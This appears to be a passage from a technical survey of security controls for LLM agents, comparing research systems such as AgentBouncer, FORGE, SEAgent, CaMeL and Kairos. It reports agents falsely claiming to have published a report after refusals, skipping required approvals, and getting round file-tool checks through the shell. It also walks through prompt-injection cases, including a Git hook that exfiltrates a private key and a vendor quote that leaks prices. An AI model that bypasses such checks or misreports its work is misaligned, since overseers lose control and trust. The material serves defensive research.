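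Differences of a few points in tasks solved are probably noise, since there were only 85 tasks, but the large differences are informative. LlamaGuard-Tool blocked almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel often detected an attack and killed the program responsible, but in 24 cases the full damage had already happened.

AgentBouncer wrongly blocked at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. In a typical case, it blocks a command that lists files from looking up the owners' names, so the command prints the owners' ID numbers instead.

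Thirty-six attacks got past AgentBouncer. Most were small steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attempts to write malicious code into the shell's start-up file succeeded, because the arbiter received the file's name but not the text being written to it. The caches caused two of the 36 failures.

The profile and caches make the design practical. An average task produced 28,167 access requests, and the arbiter decided only 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would have cost about $13 and taken 25.5 hours per task. With the profile and caches, AgentBouncer added $0.0036, or 38%, to the cost of a task and raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds. The delay is acceptable when an agent works in the background but annoying when a developer is waiting.

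The fixed profile in the last row of the table didn't allow the agent to write to the repository it was supposed to fix, which any competent administrator would have allowed. The result is therefore weak evidence that a fixed policy can't do this job. A fairer comparison, which Joos and Pradel don't report, would use a fixed profile with a writable project folder and a short list of approved servers.

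### What is lost when a model decides

Anderson wanted a checking mechanism small enough to analyse completely, which an LLM is not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes models in this role as "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". A model's decisions can vary randomly. There is also no formal specification of which requests it should allow after which events, so nobody can prove that it will make the right decisions.

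AgentBouncer sends very few requests to its model arbiter, but no simple rule could settle those requests. The arbiter reads the task description, the tool call and the agent's stated reason, any of which an attacker may have influenced. Attacks that put text into the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, against 7.1% for the others, although most of those successes weren't clearly harmful actions. All four types of attack targeted the agent, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who writes text to fool the arbiter.

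Switching models can also change the decisions, even if no one edits a rule. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, 7.65% of attacks succeeded. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantees and recommend using AgentBouncer alongside least-privilege access control.

A model still catches more dangerous commands than the person it often replaces. Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and says that a classifier will take over these decisions by default on most plans. Hightower (2026), who writes that "the classifier is not a policy," reports from Anthropic's own study that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier 89%, but an 11% miss rate is far too high for a rule that must always hold.

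### Effects without meaning, meaning without effects

AgentBouncer needs a model because a system call shows what a program is doing but very little about what that action means. A check in the kernel can detect that a program is writing to `lib/parser.c`, but not whether the project's rules forbid changes to that folder. Checking the tool call instead can show that the agent is running the tests to confirm a bug fix, but not what the tests will do to the machine.

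Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or put conditions on an action. For 83% of them, software could in principle detect a violation from files or system events, but only 26.4% of those spelled out the commands and paths that a check would need. A typical policy without these details is "Never modify upstream source code", which nobody can enforce without knowing which folders contain upstream code.

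ActPlane gives this job to the agent, which has usually read the repository already. The agent writes concrete rules and the kernel enforces them. Rules loaded before the agent starts are binding, and the agent's own rules can only add restrictions. An attacker who takes over the agent can stop it from adding restrictions but can't remove the ones loaded before it started. ActPlane also explains each refusal, since a bare error code doesn't help an agent correct its mistake.

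In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, Zheng and colleagues had an agent generate safety rules and loaded them before each task. The rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. Enforcing them added 1.9% to agent tasks' running time, far less than AgentBouncer's arbiter adds, because programs don't have to wait for a model's output. But a rule that identifies a program by name does not cover other programs that do the same job.

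*AgentKernel* (2026) also divides the work between two levels. A high-level check uses the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted system calls. The kernel then restricts the tool, and every program it starts, to that list. This guarantees that a malicious tool can't exceed the list, but any mistake in the high-level check carries over into the list.

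### Combining a guard with a sandbox

When two layers disagree, the outcome depends on how the system combines their decisions, as with two XACML rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tests this on a coding agent whose ordinary tasks include uploading a status report to an approved service. A guard checks the tool calls that the model proposes. A sandbox protects certain files and blocks all network access, including the upload. A mediator outside the sandbox makes the upload possible again by sending any web request that the guard has approved.

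In some of the attacks, injected text leads the agent to put a secret into a request to the approved service. The guard receives the whole request, but its rule checks only the destination. The table gives the results of the largest test.

| Controls | Attack runs with harm, of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard and sandbox, with mediator | 4 | 24 |
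| The same, but the mediator also searches for lines from secret files | 2 | 24 |

On its own, the guard missed two changes to protected files and four leaks of the secret. Adding the sandbox and mediator prevented the file changes but none of the leaks. For web requests, the mediator had in effect introduced a permit-overrides rule, because the guard's approval overrode the sandbox's refusal.

A separate test used two existing products, the SafeAgents guard and the OpenShell sandbox. When a request had to pass both, none of the nine valid attack runs caused harm, but the agent completed only two of four ordinary runs. The sandbox alone also had no harmful runs and completed two of four, so requiring both layers gave no visible advantage. With a mediator, the agent completed all four ordinary runs, but two of seven valid attack runs leaked the secret. Twelve of the 80 runs produced no usable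 result because the guard's model failed to return a readable verdict.

The last check in the table, which searched for lines from secret files, failed when the agent sent a secret value without the rest of its line. Singh and Srinivasa then tried a mediator that accepted only four exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. After every refusal, the agent claimed it had published the report. A final version accepted several ways of writing a line break. It delivered both legitimate reports and still blocked both attacks.

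The samples are tiny, with one model, handwritten attacks and two repeats of each task, so the percentages mean little. The cause of the leaks is still clear from the design. The sandbox could have blocked them all, but the mediator bypassed it because of a check that did not examine the contents.

### Replacing general tools with narrow ones

The final mediator is almost a narrow, typed tool. A general web-request tool can send any content to any address, whereas a `publish_status` tool could accept only one kind of message for one address. A policy could then check every part of a `publish_status` call, as it can with a refund.

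Adding narrow tools limits an agent only if the general tool is removed. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) lists the tools in one coding agent's session and sorts what they could do into ten types of effect. Five of the ten were still possible through the shell after every tool named for an effect was removed. If an administrator adds a carefully designed file-deletion tool but keeps the shell, the agent can still delete files through the shell.

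Some agents lose little when the shell is removed. The retailer's service agent looks up orders and issues refunds, so it doesn't need to run Python. A coding agent loses much more. One AgentSpec rule blocked every direct use of Python, which gives a rough idea of the loss. The agent still solved 63.5% of its tasks, compared with 71.5% without any defence, but the code it submitted was mostly untested. Other AgentSpec rules also blocked useful work, so the Python rule may not account for the whole drop.

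Someone also has to build each narrow tool before the agent needs it. Listing every operation a bug fix will require would mean doing much of the work first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which it calls safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use a shell inside a sandbox that holds no passwords or other secrets, and to provide narrow tools for actions that must reach outside it, such as publishing a report. The narrow tools still need checks on what they do. `validate_patch` took a single argument and had a harmless description, but it deleted a password file. Even a `run_tests` tool that takes no arguments and does what its description says will run whatever code is in the repository, so it belongs inside the sandbox with the shell.

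## Policies that depend on what happened before

A policy can check every argument of a narrow tool and still miss harm that only several calls together produce. Suppose the purchasing clerk asks an agent to read a quote from a registered vendor and reply to it. The quote contains an injected instruction to include the company's internal price list in the reply. The agent makes three calls:

1. It reads the vendor's quote, which the clerk may read.
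2. It reads the price list, which is confidential, but the clerk may read that too.
3. It asks to send the vendor an email with the prices typed into the message. Rule A permits purchasing staff to write to registered vendors. Rule B forbids sending confidential files outside the company, but the email has no file attached, so the rule doesn't apply.

The policy permits all three calls, and the prices leave the company. A rule can stop the email only if it checks what the agent read earlier. For example, it could forbid external email once the agent has read both untrusted text and confidential data.

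### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it does is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
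- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. In symbols, if P(σ) means that run σ obeys the policy, then

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ¬P(σ[..i] τ)

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. If a run breaks the policy, then after some step every continuation also breaks it, so a monitor can halt the program just before that step.

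Schneider writes such policies as automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. One example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no move for sending, so the monitor halts a program that tries. The rule for the clerk's agent needs four states:

| What the agent has read | It reads untrusted text | It reads confidential data | It sends external email |
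|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Untrusted only | Confidential only | Allowed |
| Untrusted only | Untrusted only | Both | Allowed |
| Confidential only | Both | Confidential only | Allowed |
| Both | Both | Both | Refused |

The quote moves the agent from "neither" to "untrusted only", the price list moves it to "both", and the monitor refuses the email.

A rule that no information may flow from the price list to the vendor is not a safety property, though it looks similar. Whether the prices influenced the email depends on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different. If it would have written the same email, nothing leaked, but watching a single run cannot establish that. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, which prevents leaks but also forbids some harmless runs. The automaton above is a rule of this kind, and would refuse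 a reply that says only "thank you" if the agent had opened both documents.

A monitor that works by halting an agent also can't make it do something, such as pay a vendor, though it can stop a duplicate payment. It can't even enforce every safety property, because it has to be able to stop the step that would violate it. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten minutes for access to a file, because it can't stop time from passing.

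### Monitors that drop or add actions

Agent systems rarely halt the agent. They refuse a call, return an error and let the agent try something else. According to Schneider, this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor could go further and rewrite the sequence of actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what that adds. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three.

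A monitor should be sound and transparent. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. A monitor could be sound by blocking everything, so the problem is interesting only because the monitor must also be transparent.

The extra powers to suppress and insert actions don't help under a strict reading of transparency, in which the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before it considers the next. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, truncation, suppression and insertion automata then all enforce exactly the safety properties. They can't enforce a policy that allows a bad start if a later action puts it right, because the monitor would have to alter the start in case the repair never comes and leave it alone in case it does.

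The powers start to matter when the result only has to be equivalent to what the program attempted. In one of Ligatti and colleagues' examples, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A monitor that can only halt has no safe choice when the unauthenticated login arrives, because letting it through may break the policy and halting may block a valid run. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login and waits. If an authenticated login follows, the result is equivalent to what the program attempted, and if none follows, no login has taken place.

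If company policy requires a supervisor's approval for each external email, an agent's monitor could use both powers, holding the email when the agent proposes it and sending it when the approval arrives. This works because the agent can continue without an answer from the email tool. It wouldn't work for a web search, and Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict reading when a program needs a result before it can continue.

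Monitors also control some actions better than others. The clerk's monitor can hold the agent's email, but it can only observe a colleague editing the price list. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) arranges actions in a lattice, a kind of partial ranking, by how much control the monitor has over each. Earlier work had divided actions into just two groups, those a monitor can suppress or insert and those it can only observe.

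### How FORGE derives a refusal

The four-state automaton tracks one agent. When several agents work at once, the order of events in a log is misleading, because one agent may read a confidential file and another may then send an email that has nothing to do with it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), released in February and since revised, describes FORGE, a system that records which events may have influenced which others.

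It keeps an event graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge runs from one event to a later one that may depend on it, such as from a tool call to its result. A message from an LLM gets an edge from every message in the history the model received, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. Some of these edges may be superfluous and cause unnecessary refusals, but omitting a real dependency may hide an attack.

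Administrators write policies in Datalog, a rule language first developed for querying databases. The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)` | Untrusted input is tainted |
| T2 | `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d)` | Anything that depends on a tainted event is tainted |
| S1 | `HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e)` | Sensitive input carries a secret |
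| S2 | `HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d)` | Anything that depends on a secret carries it |
| D | `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)` | Refuse an external message that is both |

T2 and S2 are recursive, meaning each uses its own conclusion as a condition. They carry a label along a chain of any length, such as from a document to a message, then to a second agent, then to that agent's tool call.

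Call the vendor's quote v3, the price list v5 and the proposed email v6. FORGE supplies five facts: `UntrustedInput(v3)`, `SensitiveInput(v5)`, `DependsOn(v6, v3)`, `DependsOn(v6, v5)` and `ExternalSend(v6)`. The refusal follows in five steps:

1. T1 and `UntrustedInput(v3)` give `Tainted(v3)`.
2. T2, `DependsOn(v6, v3)` and `Tainted(v3)` give `Tainted(v6)`.
3. S1 and `SensitiveInput(v5)` give `HasSecret(v5)`.
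4. S2, `DependsOn(v6, v5)` and `HasSecret(v5)` give `HasSecret(v6)`.
5. D, `ExternalSend(v6)`, `Tainted(v6)` and `HasSecret(v6)` give `Deny(v6)`.

FORGE then applies deny-overrides, so this Deny blocks the email even if rule A also produced an Allow. If the rules produce neither a Deny nor an Allow, FORGE uses a default that the company chooses. Datalog always finishes with one answer, so FORGE has no equivalent of XACML's Indeterminate.

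Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if nobody has marked the price list as sensitive, step 3 fails, rule D doesn't apply and the email goes out, just as it did when XACML's optional attribute was missing. Palumbo and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on accurate facts and on every relevant action passing through the monitor.

### What FORGE did in tests

In a test much like the clerk's email, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed the harmless task every time. Five trials are very few, but the result is unsurprising given the rules.

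Rules about history can enforce the order of steps as well as track secrets. In a system that searches US drug labels for side effects, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the government's database. Without FORGE, the agents skipped this step 40 times in 15 trials. FORGE allowed a query only if the history of the same agent session contained an approval, so approvals didn't carry over between sessions. Unauthorised queries fell to zero and all 15 answers were still correct, though the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. In a coding assistant, another FORGE policy blocked the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. An earlier scan wouldn't be enough, since the agent might have changed the code afterwards.

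FORGE returns an explanation with each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. These refusals sometimes helped agents finish their work. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on simulated airline customer service tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. The median check took under a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once.

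Someone still has to write the policy in Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's written rules five times, and two of the five translations performed as well as the handwritten policy. Their method checks each translation against a language model's judgement, but the same model does both the translating and the judging, so if it misreads a rule the same way both times, the check misses the error.

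### SEAgent puts attributes on the path

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues released in January 2026, is closer to ordinary ABAC. It keeps a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and a policy tests the attributes of whatever lies along a path. Each tool has five attributes:

- what it acts on (something local, external or physical)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
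- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether its output is general or personal

Agents have an attribute for whether they come from a verified source, and databases have attributes for trust and privacy. One of the supplied policies blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a later tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The policy doesn't name particular tools, so it covers a new tool as soon as somebody labels it.

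The same approach handles confused deputy attacks between two agents. In Ji and colleagues' example, a web-search agent from an unverified source asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission, but SEAgent refuses because the request passes from an unverified agent to a highly sensitive tool.

The supplied policy would be too strict for the clerk. If the email tool counts as moderately or highly sensitive, SEAgent blocks the reply once the agent has read the quote, whether or not it opened the price list, so the agent could never answer a vendor. The company could change the policy to ask the clerk instead, and the clerk could then choose to always allow this path. But SEAgent would then also allow the path when a quote is malicious.

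SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific, applies the first match, and allows the call if none matches. A wrong label can therefore disable a protection without raising an error. A misspelling might do the same. The published policy on external content has "integrality" where the attribute is "integrity", though this is presumably only a typo in the paper.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero on AgentDojo, and to zero in every category of InjecAgent, another set of prompt injections. Ji and colleagues measured lost work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't measure how much work SEAgent would lose on AgentDojo or InjecAgent. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would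 fix the false alarms but also mean trusting a site that anyone can edit.

The design assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, and that labels stay fixed while the system runs. In the multi-agent benchmark, Ji and colleagues didn't label the tools or enforce policies, so those results measure only overhead and general performance.

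SEAgent clears both its graph and the text in the model's context after each round of a conversation. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning would taint a harmless request for a photo in the afternoon. Clearing only the graph would leave the text in context, so an instruction to "grant location access on next request" could take effect after the record of its origin had gone. A separate model then selects the earlier entries that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores their text and their links in the graph. With this memory switched on, an average of 68.29% of tool calls on API-Bank were correct, against 72.97% for an unprotected agent.

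### How taint spreads

SEAgent's two false alarms are mild examples of the main weakness of these systems. Everything in a model's context may influence its next action, so a cautious monitor has to treat everything the agent does after reading one untrusted document as tainted. An agent that routinely reads email and web pages will be tainted within minutes. If the clerk asks the same agent to pay a different vendor or delete an old draft after it has read the first quote, the monitor has to treat those actions as tainted too.

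FIDES, a 2025 design by Costa and colleagues, shows how restrictive a history-dependent policy can be. It labels information by whether the source is trustworthy and how confidential the content is. Its policy blocks any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and blocks any disclosure of confidential content to a destination without clearance.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote this policy in Datalog and compared it on AgentDojo with their own rules, which check each argument of a call separately. They also tested a filter in which a model selects the permitted tools from the user's request. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and for every result in the table, a prompt repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

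| Defence added to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Rules for each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES policy stopped nearly all the attacks but also more than half of the useful work. This probably understates what FIDES can do, because FORGE reproduced only the policy. The full design can also hide a tool's result from the planning model until it is needed, which keeps the context clean for longer.

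The benchmark counted some attempts that FORGE blocked as successes, and the table includes them. Without them, the attack success rates for the two FORGE policies fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. In all the remaining successes, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which never reached the monitor because it isn't a tool call.

### Checking where each argument came from

Palumbo and colleagues' own rules let a tainted agent act if the important parts of the action come from the user or another trusted source. The agent can email an address that the clerk typed, even after reading a malicious quote, but not one that appears only in the quote. The user must also have asked for that type of action, so a request to summarise a folder doesn't authorise deletions, even of files the user mentioned.

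Some requests describe a target without naming it. If the user says to delete the largest file, its name appears only in the tool's listing, along with the names of all the other files. FORGE works out the largest file from the listing and checks that the agent chose the same one. This check alone wasn't enough, because an agent that deletes the largest file and lists the folder again finds a new largest file. A further rule refuses the deletion if any listing in the context shows a different largest file.

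Each such case needs its own rule, and the rules have gaps. In a few runs without the repeated prompt, the agent booked the hotel that the attacker wanted. The user had asked for a highly rated hotel under a certain price, but no rule checked price or rating. The rules also compare less favorably with the tool filter than with FIDES. Rules for each argument reduced successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed fell by about 11 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

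Checking only the destination of the clerk's email would let the prices through, because the clerk asked for a reply to this vendor and the address therefore comes from a trusted source. The company would still need rule D or something like it.

### Planning before reading

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text for the program but can't change its steps. For the clerk, the program would read the quote, draft an answer and send it, and the injected instruction couldn't add a step that opens the price list.

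The plan can still go wrong inside a permitted step. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL with a homeowner who asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The program was correct, but an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the attacker got access. Tracking the source of the ID wouldn't obviously help, since both IDs arrived in the same message.

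Fixing the plan in advance also limits what an agent can do. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, Progent (the system with updatable task policies) and their own system, Kairos, on AgentDojo. All the agents used GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
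| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL has the best security in the table but completes fewer than half of the tasks. Hempel and colleagues left it out of a second benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to keep planning as it learns more. Progent did much worse here than in its developers' own test, which used a different model and in which 1.0% of attacks succeeded. This difference is a good reason not to compare percentages across papers.

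### Holding effects until more is known

Kairos, published in October 2026, uses the power to suppress an action and insert it later. A monitor that has to answer at once must often decide before the evidence exists. For example, an agent setting up a software project reads a guide that tells it to install a Git hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many honest guides say the same. Kairos handles it like this:

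1. The agent writes the hook. No rule forbids this, but the content came from an untrusted guide, so Kairos defers the decision. It puts the file in a staged copy of the project and leaves the real one unchanged.
2. The agent carries on in the staged copy and saves its work, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the policy refuses.
4. A decision oracle, which can be a person or a language model, reviews the user's task and the record of events. It rejects the hook, and Kairos discards it.

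If the hook had only reformatted the code, the oracle could have released it, and Kairos would have copied it into the real project. Hempel and colleagues call this last step a commit, as in databases, where a transaction's changes become permanent all at once.

The policy settles most cases without the oracle. It refuses an effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the recipient has clearance for the data. It defers everything else to the oracle, which can release a deferred effect but cannot override a refusal.

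How long Kairos can wait depends on the effect. File changes can stay in the staged copy. An outgoing request that changes something, such as sending an email, can wait at a network proxy while the agent receives a stand-in reply. The oracle has to decide on a request for a web page immediately, because the agent needs the page. When the oracle refuses a held effect, Kairos notifies the agent, because it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context.

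The clerk supplies the vendor's address, but the vendor has no clearance for internal prices, so Kairos would hold the email for the oracle. It recognises the prices by matching text, ignoring capitals and spaces. If the agent rounded the prices or wrote them out in words, Kairos would miss them and send the email. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values in this way.

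About half of the tasks Kairos completes depend on deferral and the oracle. When Hempel and colleagues had it refuse everything the policy would have deferred, the share of tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. Using a model as the oracle increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. Both increases are modest next to that of CaMeL, whose developers report that it uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

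Waiting works less well on long tasks. Without an attack, Kairos completed 51.7% of AgentDyn tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent. Later steps often depended on an effect Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past a single held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%. Releasing an effect doesn't make the values in it trusted, so the same untrusted address can cause a new delay each time the agent uses it.

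The oracle is the obvious target because it has to read untrusted text to judge the effects based on that text. An attacker who kept rewriting injections to get past Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. That attacker could only see whether each attempt worked, so one who studied the oracle would probably succeed more often.

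AgentDojo's tools exist only inside the benchmark, so Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos there through an adapter rather than at the boundary of a real virtual machine. They also point out that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. Many current attacks introduce something foreign, such as the attacker's address, which a check on arguments can catch. The clerk's email involves a legitimate sender and recipient and two permitted file reads, and none of the percentages above measures how well these systems would stop it.

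### Limits on totals

Taint rules don't prevent harm that comes from the total of many permitted actions. The online retailer's gateway permits refunds under $500, so an agent can issue twenty refunds of $499 and pay out $9,980 without breaking the rule. Each refund may be for a real order that the customer named. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such totals "aggregation bounds" and consider them one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

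A cap on a total is a safety property, because the violation occurs at the payment that takes the total over the limit. If the limit is L and the agent has already paid C, the monitor should allow a further payment a only if C + a ≤ L. With a cap of $2,000, the first four refunds of $499 come to $1,996 and the monitor refuses the fifth. Schneider notes that a running total can need unlimited memory in theory, but real policies need very little. This policy needs one number for each account the retailer wants to limit.

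But most of the systems described so far have nowhere to keep that number. SEAgent's rules can compare attributes and match text, but they can't add up amounts, and SEAgent clears its graph after each round. FORGE keeps a session's history, but Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so rate limits require manual bookkeeping with timestamps, according to Palumbo and colleagues. A count kept for one session also fails if the attacker spreads the refunds over several.

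A fairly natural solution in ABAC is to treat the total as an attribute. The retailer stores the amount refunded today in its database, an information point supplies it, and a rule adds the requested amount and compares the sum with the cap. Cedar could evaluate this rule, but it can't update the total, so the retailer's software has to do that after each payment. In XACML, the update could be an obligation attached to the Permit.

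The update has to happen before the next decision. Suppose the total stands at $1,600 and two agents each ask to refund $300 at the same moment. Both requests pass the check, because $1,900 is under the cap, and the total ends up at $2,200. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money in the same operation as the check. If R is the amount reserved for payments still in progress, the test becomes

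C + R + a ≤ L

When a payment succeeds, its amount moves from R to C. When a payment fails, the system subtracts its amount from R. If the payment company doesn't answer, the amount should stay reserved until someone finds out what happened, because the payment may have gone through. A monitor that holds effects, as Kairos does, would also need to reserve the amounts of held payments, or it could approve several that together exceed the cap.

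A daily cap of $2,000 that resets at midnight lets an agent spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. A cap on any 24 consecutive hours prevents this, but the system then has to store each payment and its time instead of a single total.

The retailer must also decide whose payments to add together. If the cap applies to each customer, a fraudster with ten accounts can collect $20,000 in a day. A single cap for the whole agent lets the same fraudster use up the day's allowance early and leave honest customers without refunds. Using both caps limits the loss, but the agent-wide cap still has to be high enough for a busy day of genuine returns.

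## Whether every tool call passes the check

The cap on refunds works only if the software adds every refund to the total. Suppose the retailer's agent also has a shell, and the payment company's key is in a file that the shell can read. A script could then issue refunds directly, and the software would neither check them against the $500 rule nor count them towards the cap.

Every guarantee that an access policy gives is conditional in this way. Let E be the effects an agent causes, R the effects the enforcement point releases, and P the effects the policy permits. If the policy check is correct, then R ⊆ P. If every path to an effect goes through the enforcement point, then E ⊆ R. Only the two together give

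E ⊆ P

Testing the policy engine or proving it correct supports the first condition. The second, complete mediation, depends on how the whole system is installed. Hempel and colleagues, who built Kairos, point out that a tool-level defence has to assume complete mediation because it can't reach a script that the agent writes and runs.

### Checks that cover one tool

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and concludes that whatever a model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority. The title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged level, which is normally reserved for the kernel.

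Researchers looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven had a full match. Another 26 had a counterpart that relied on the model's cooperation or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. Fourteen had a counterpart that worked differently, and 65 had none.

The 65 includes conveniences such as a debugger, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on Li and colleagues' own analysis of documentation and design, so the 65 isn't a count of security holes. The comparison also concerns protection inside the agent, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox doesn't change the number.

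The experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues ran 13 on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to partly protected for two.

The central finding is that access checks sit in individual tools rather than in the process that runs them. A file tool may block writes outside the project folder while the shell allows them. Similarly, the built-in tools for fetching web pages check the address, but the shell does not. In one product, a real model wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. An agent can therefore get around a check just by trying another way to finish its task, even with no attacker involved.

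The permission mode matters a lot. When Li and colleagues used the mode that bypasses permission checks, the shell reached the forbidden location in all three products. In stricter modes, one product had a kernel sandbox and another asked for approval. All the runs with a real model used the same model and were unattended. The results apply only to the versions tested.

Sub-agents didn't provide an extra way around the check. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Stopping tasks was less reliable. One product reported a background task as stopped while its process was still running.

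### What an approval pause implies

A stop control that doesn't work is another gap in mediation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls (approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts) in six open-source agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses.

Suppose a customer complains, and the retailer's agent proposes an $800 refund and an email saying that the money is on its way. The retailer wants a supervisor to approve both. If the supervisor clicks "reject", the retailer expects that neither has happened. Khan turns expectations like this into a contract with four parts:

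- **Approval:** no action that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never happens.
- **Resumption:** each action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and continues.
- **Cancellation and timeouts:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

The frameworks offer no formal guarantee of this. Khan infers the contract from the controls' names, the documentation and advice to developers. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole workflow rather than one branch. Khan therefore reports mismatches with what operators are led to expect, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

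### Why parallel branches break it

LangGraph runs a workflow in steps, and all the branches in a step run at the same time. The complaint could go wrong like this:

1. The agent starts the refund and the email on two branches of the same step.
2. The refund's branch asks for approval and pauses.
3. The email's branch doesn't depend on the refund, so it continues and sends the email.
4. The step ends, and the framework passes the approval request to the supervisor.
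5. The supervisor rejects the refund, but the customer has already read that the money is coming.

A faster supervisor wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the request arrives.

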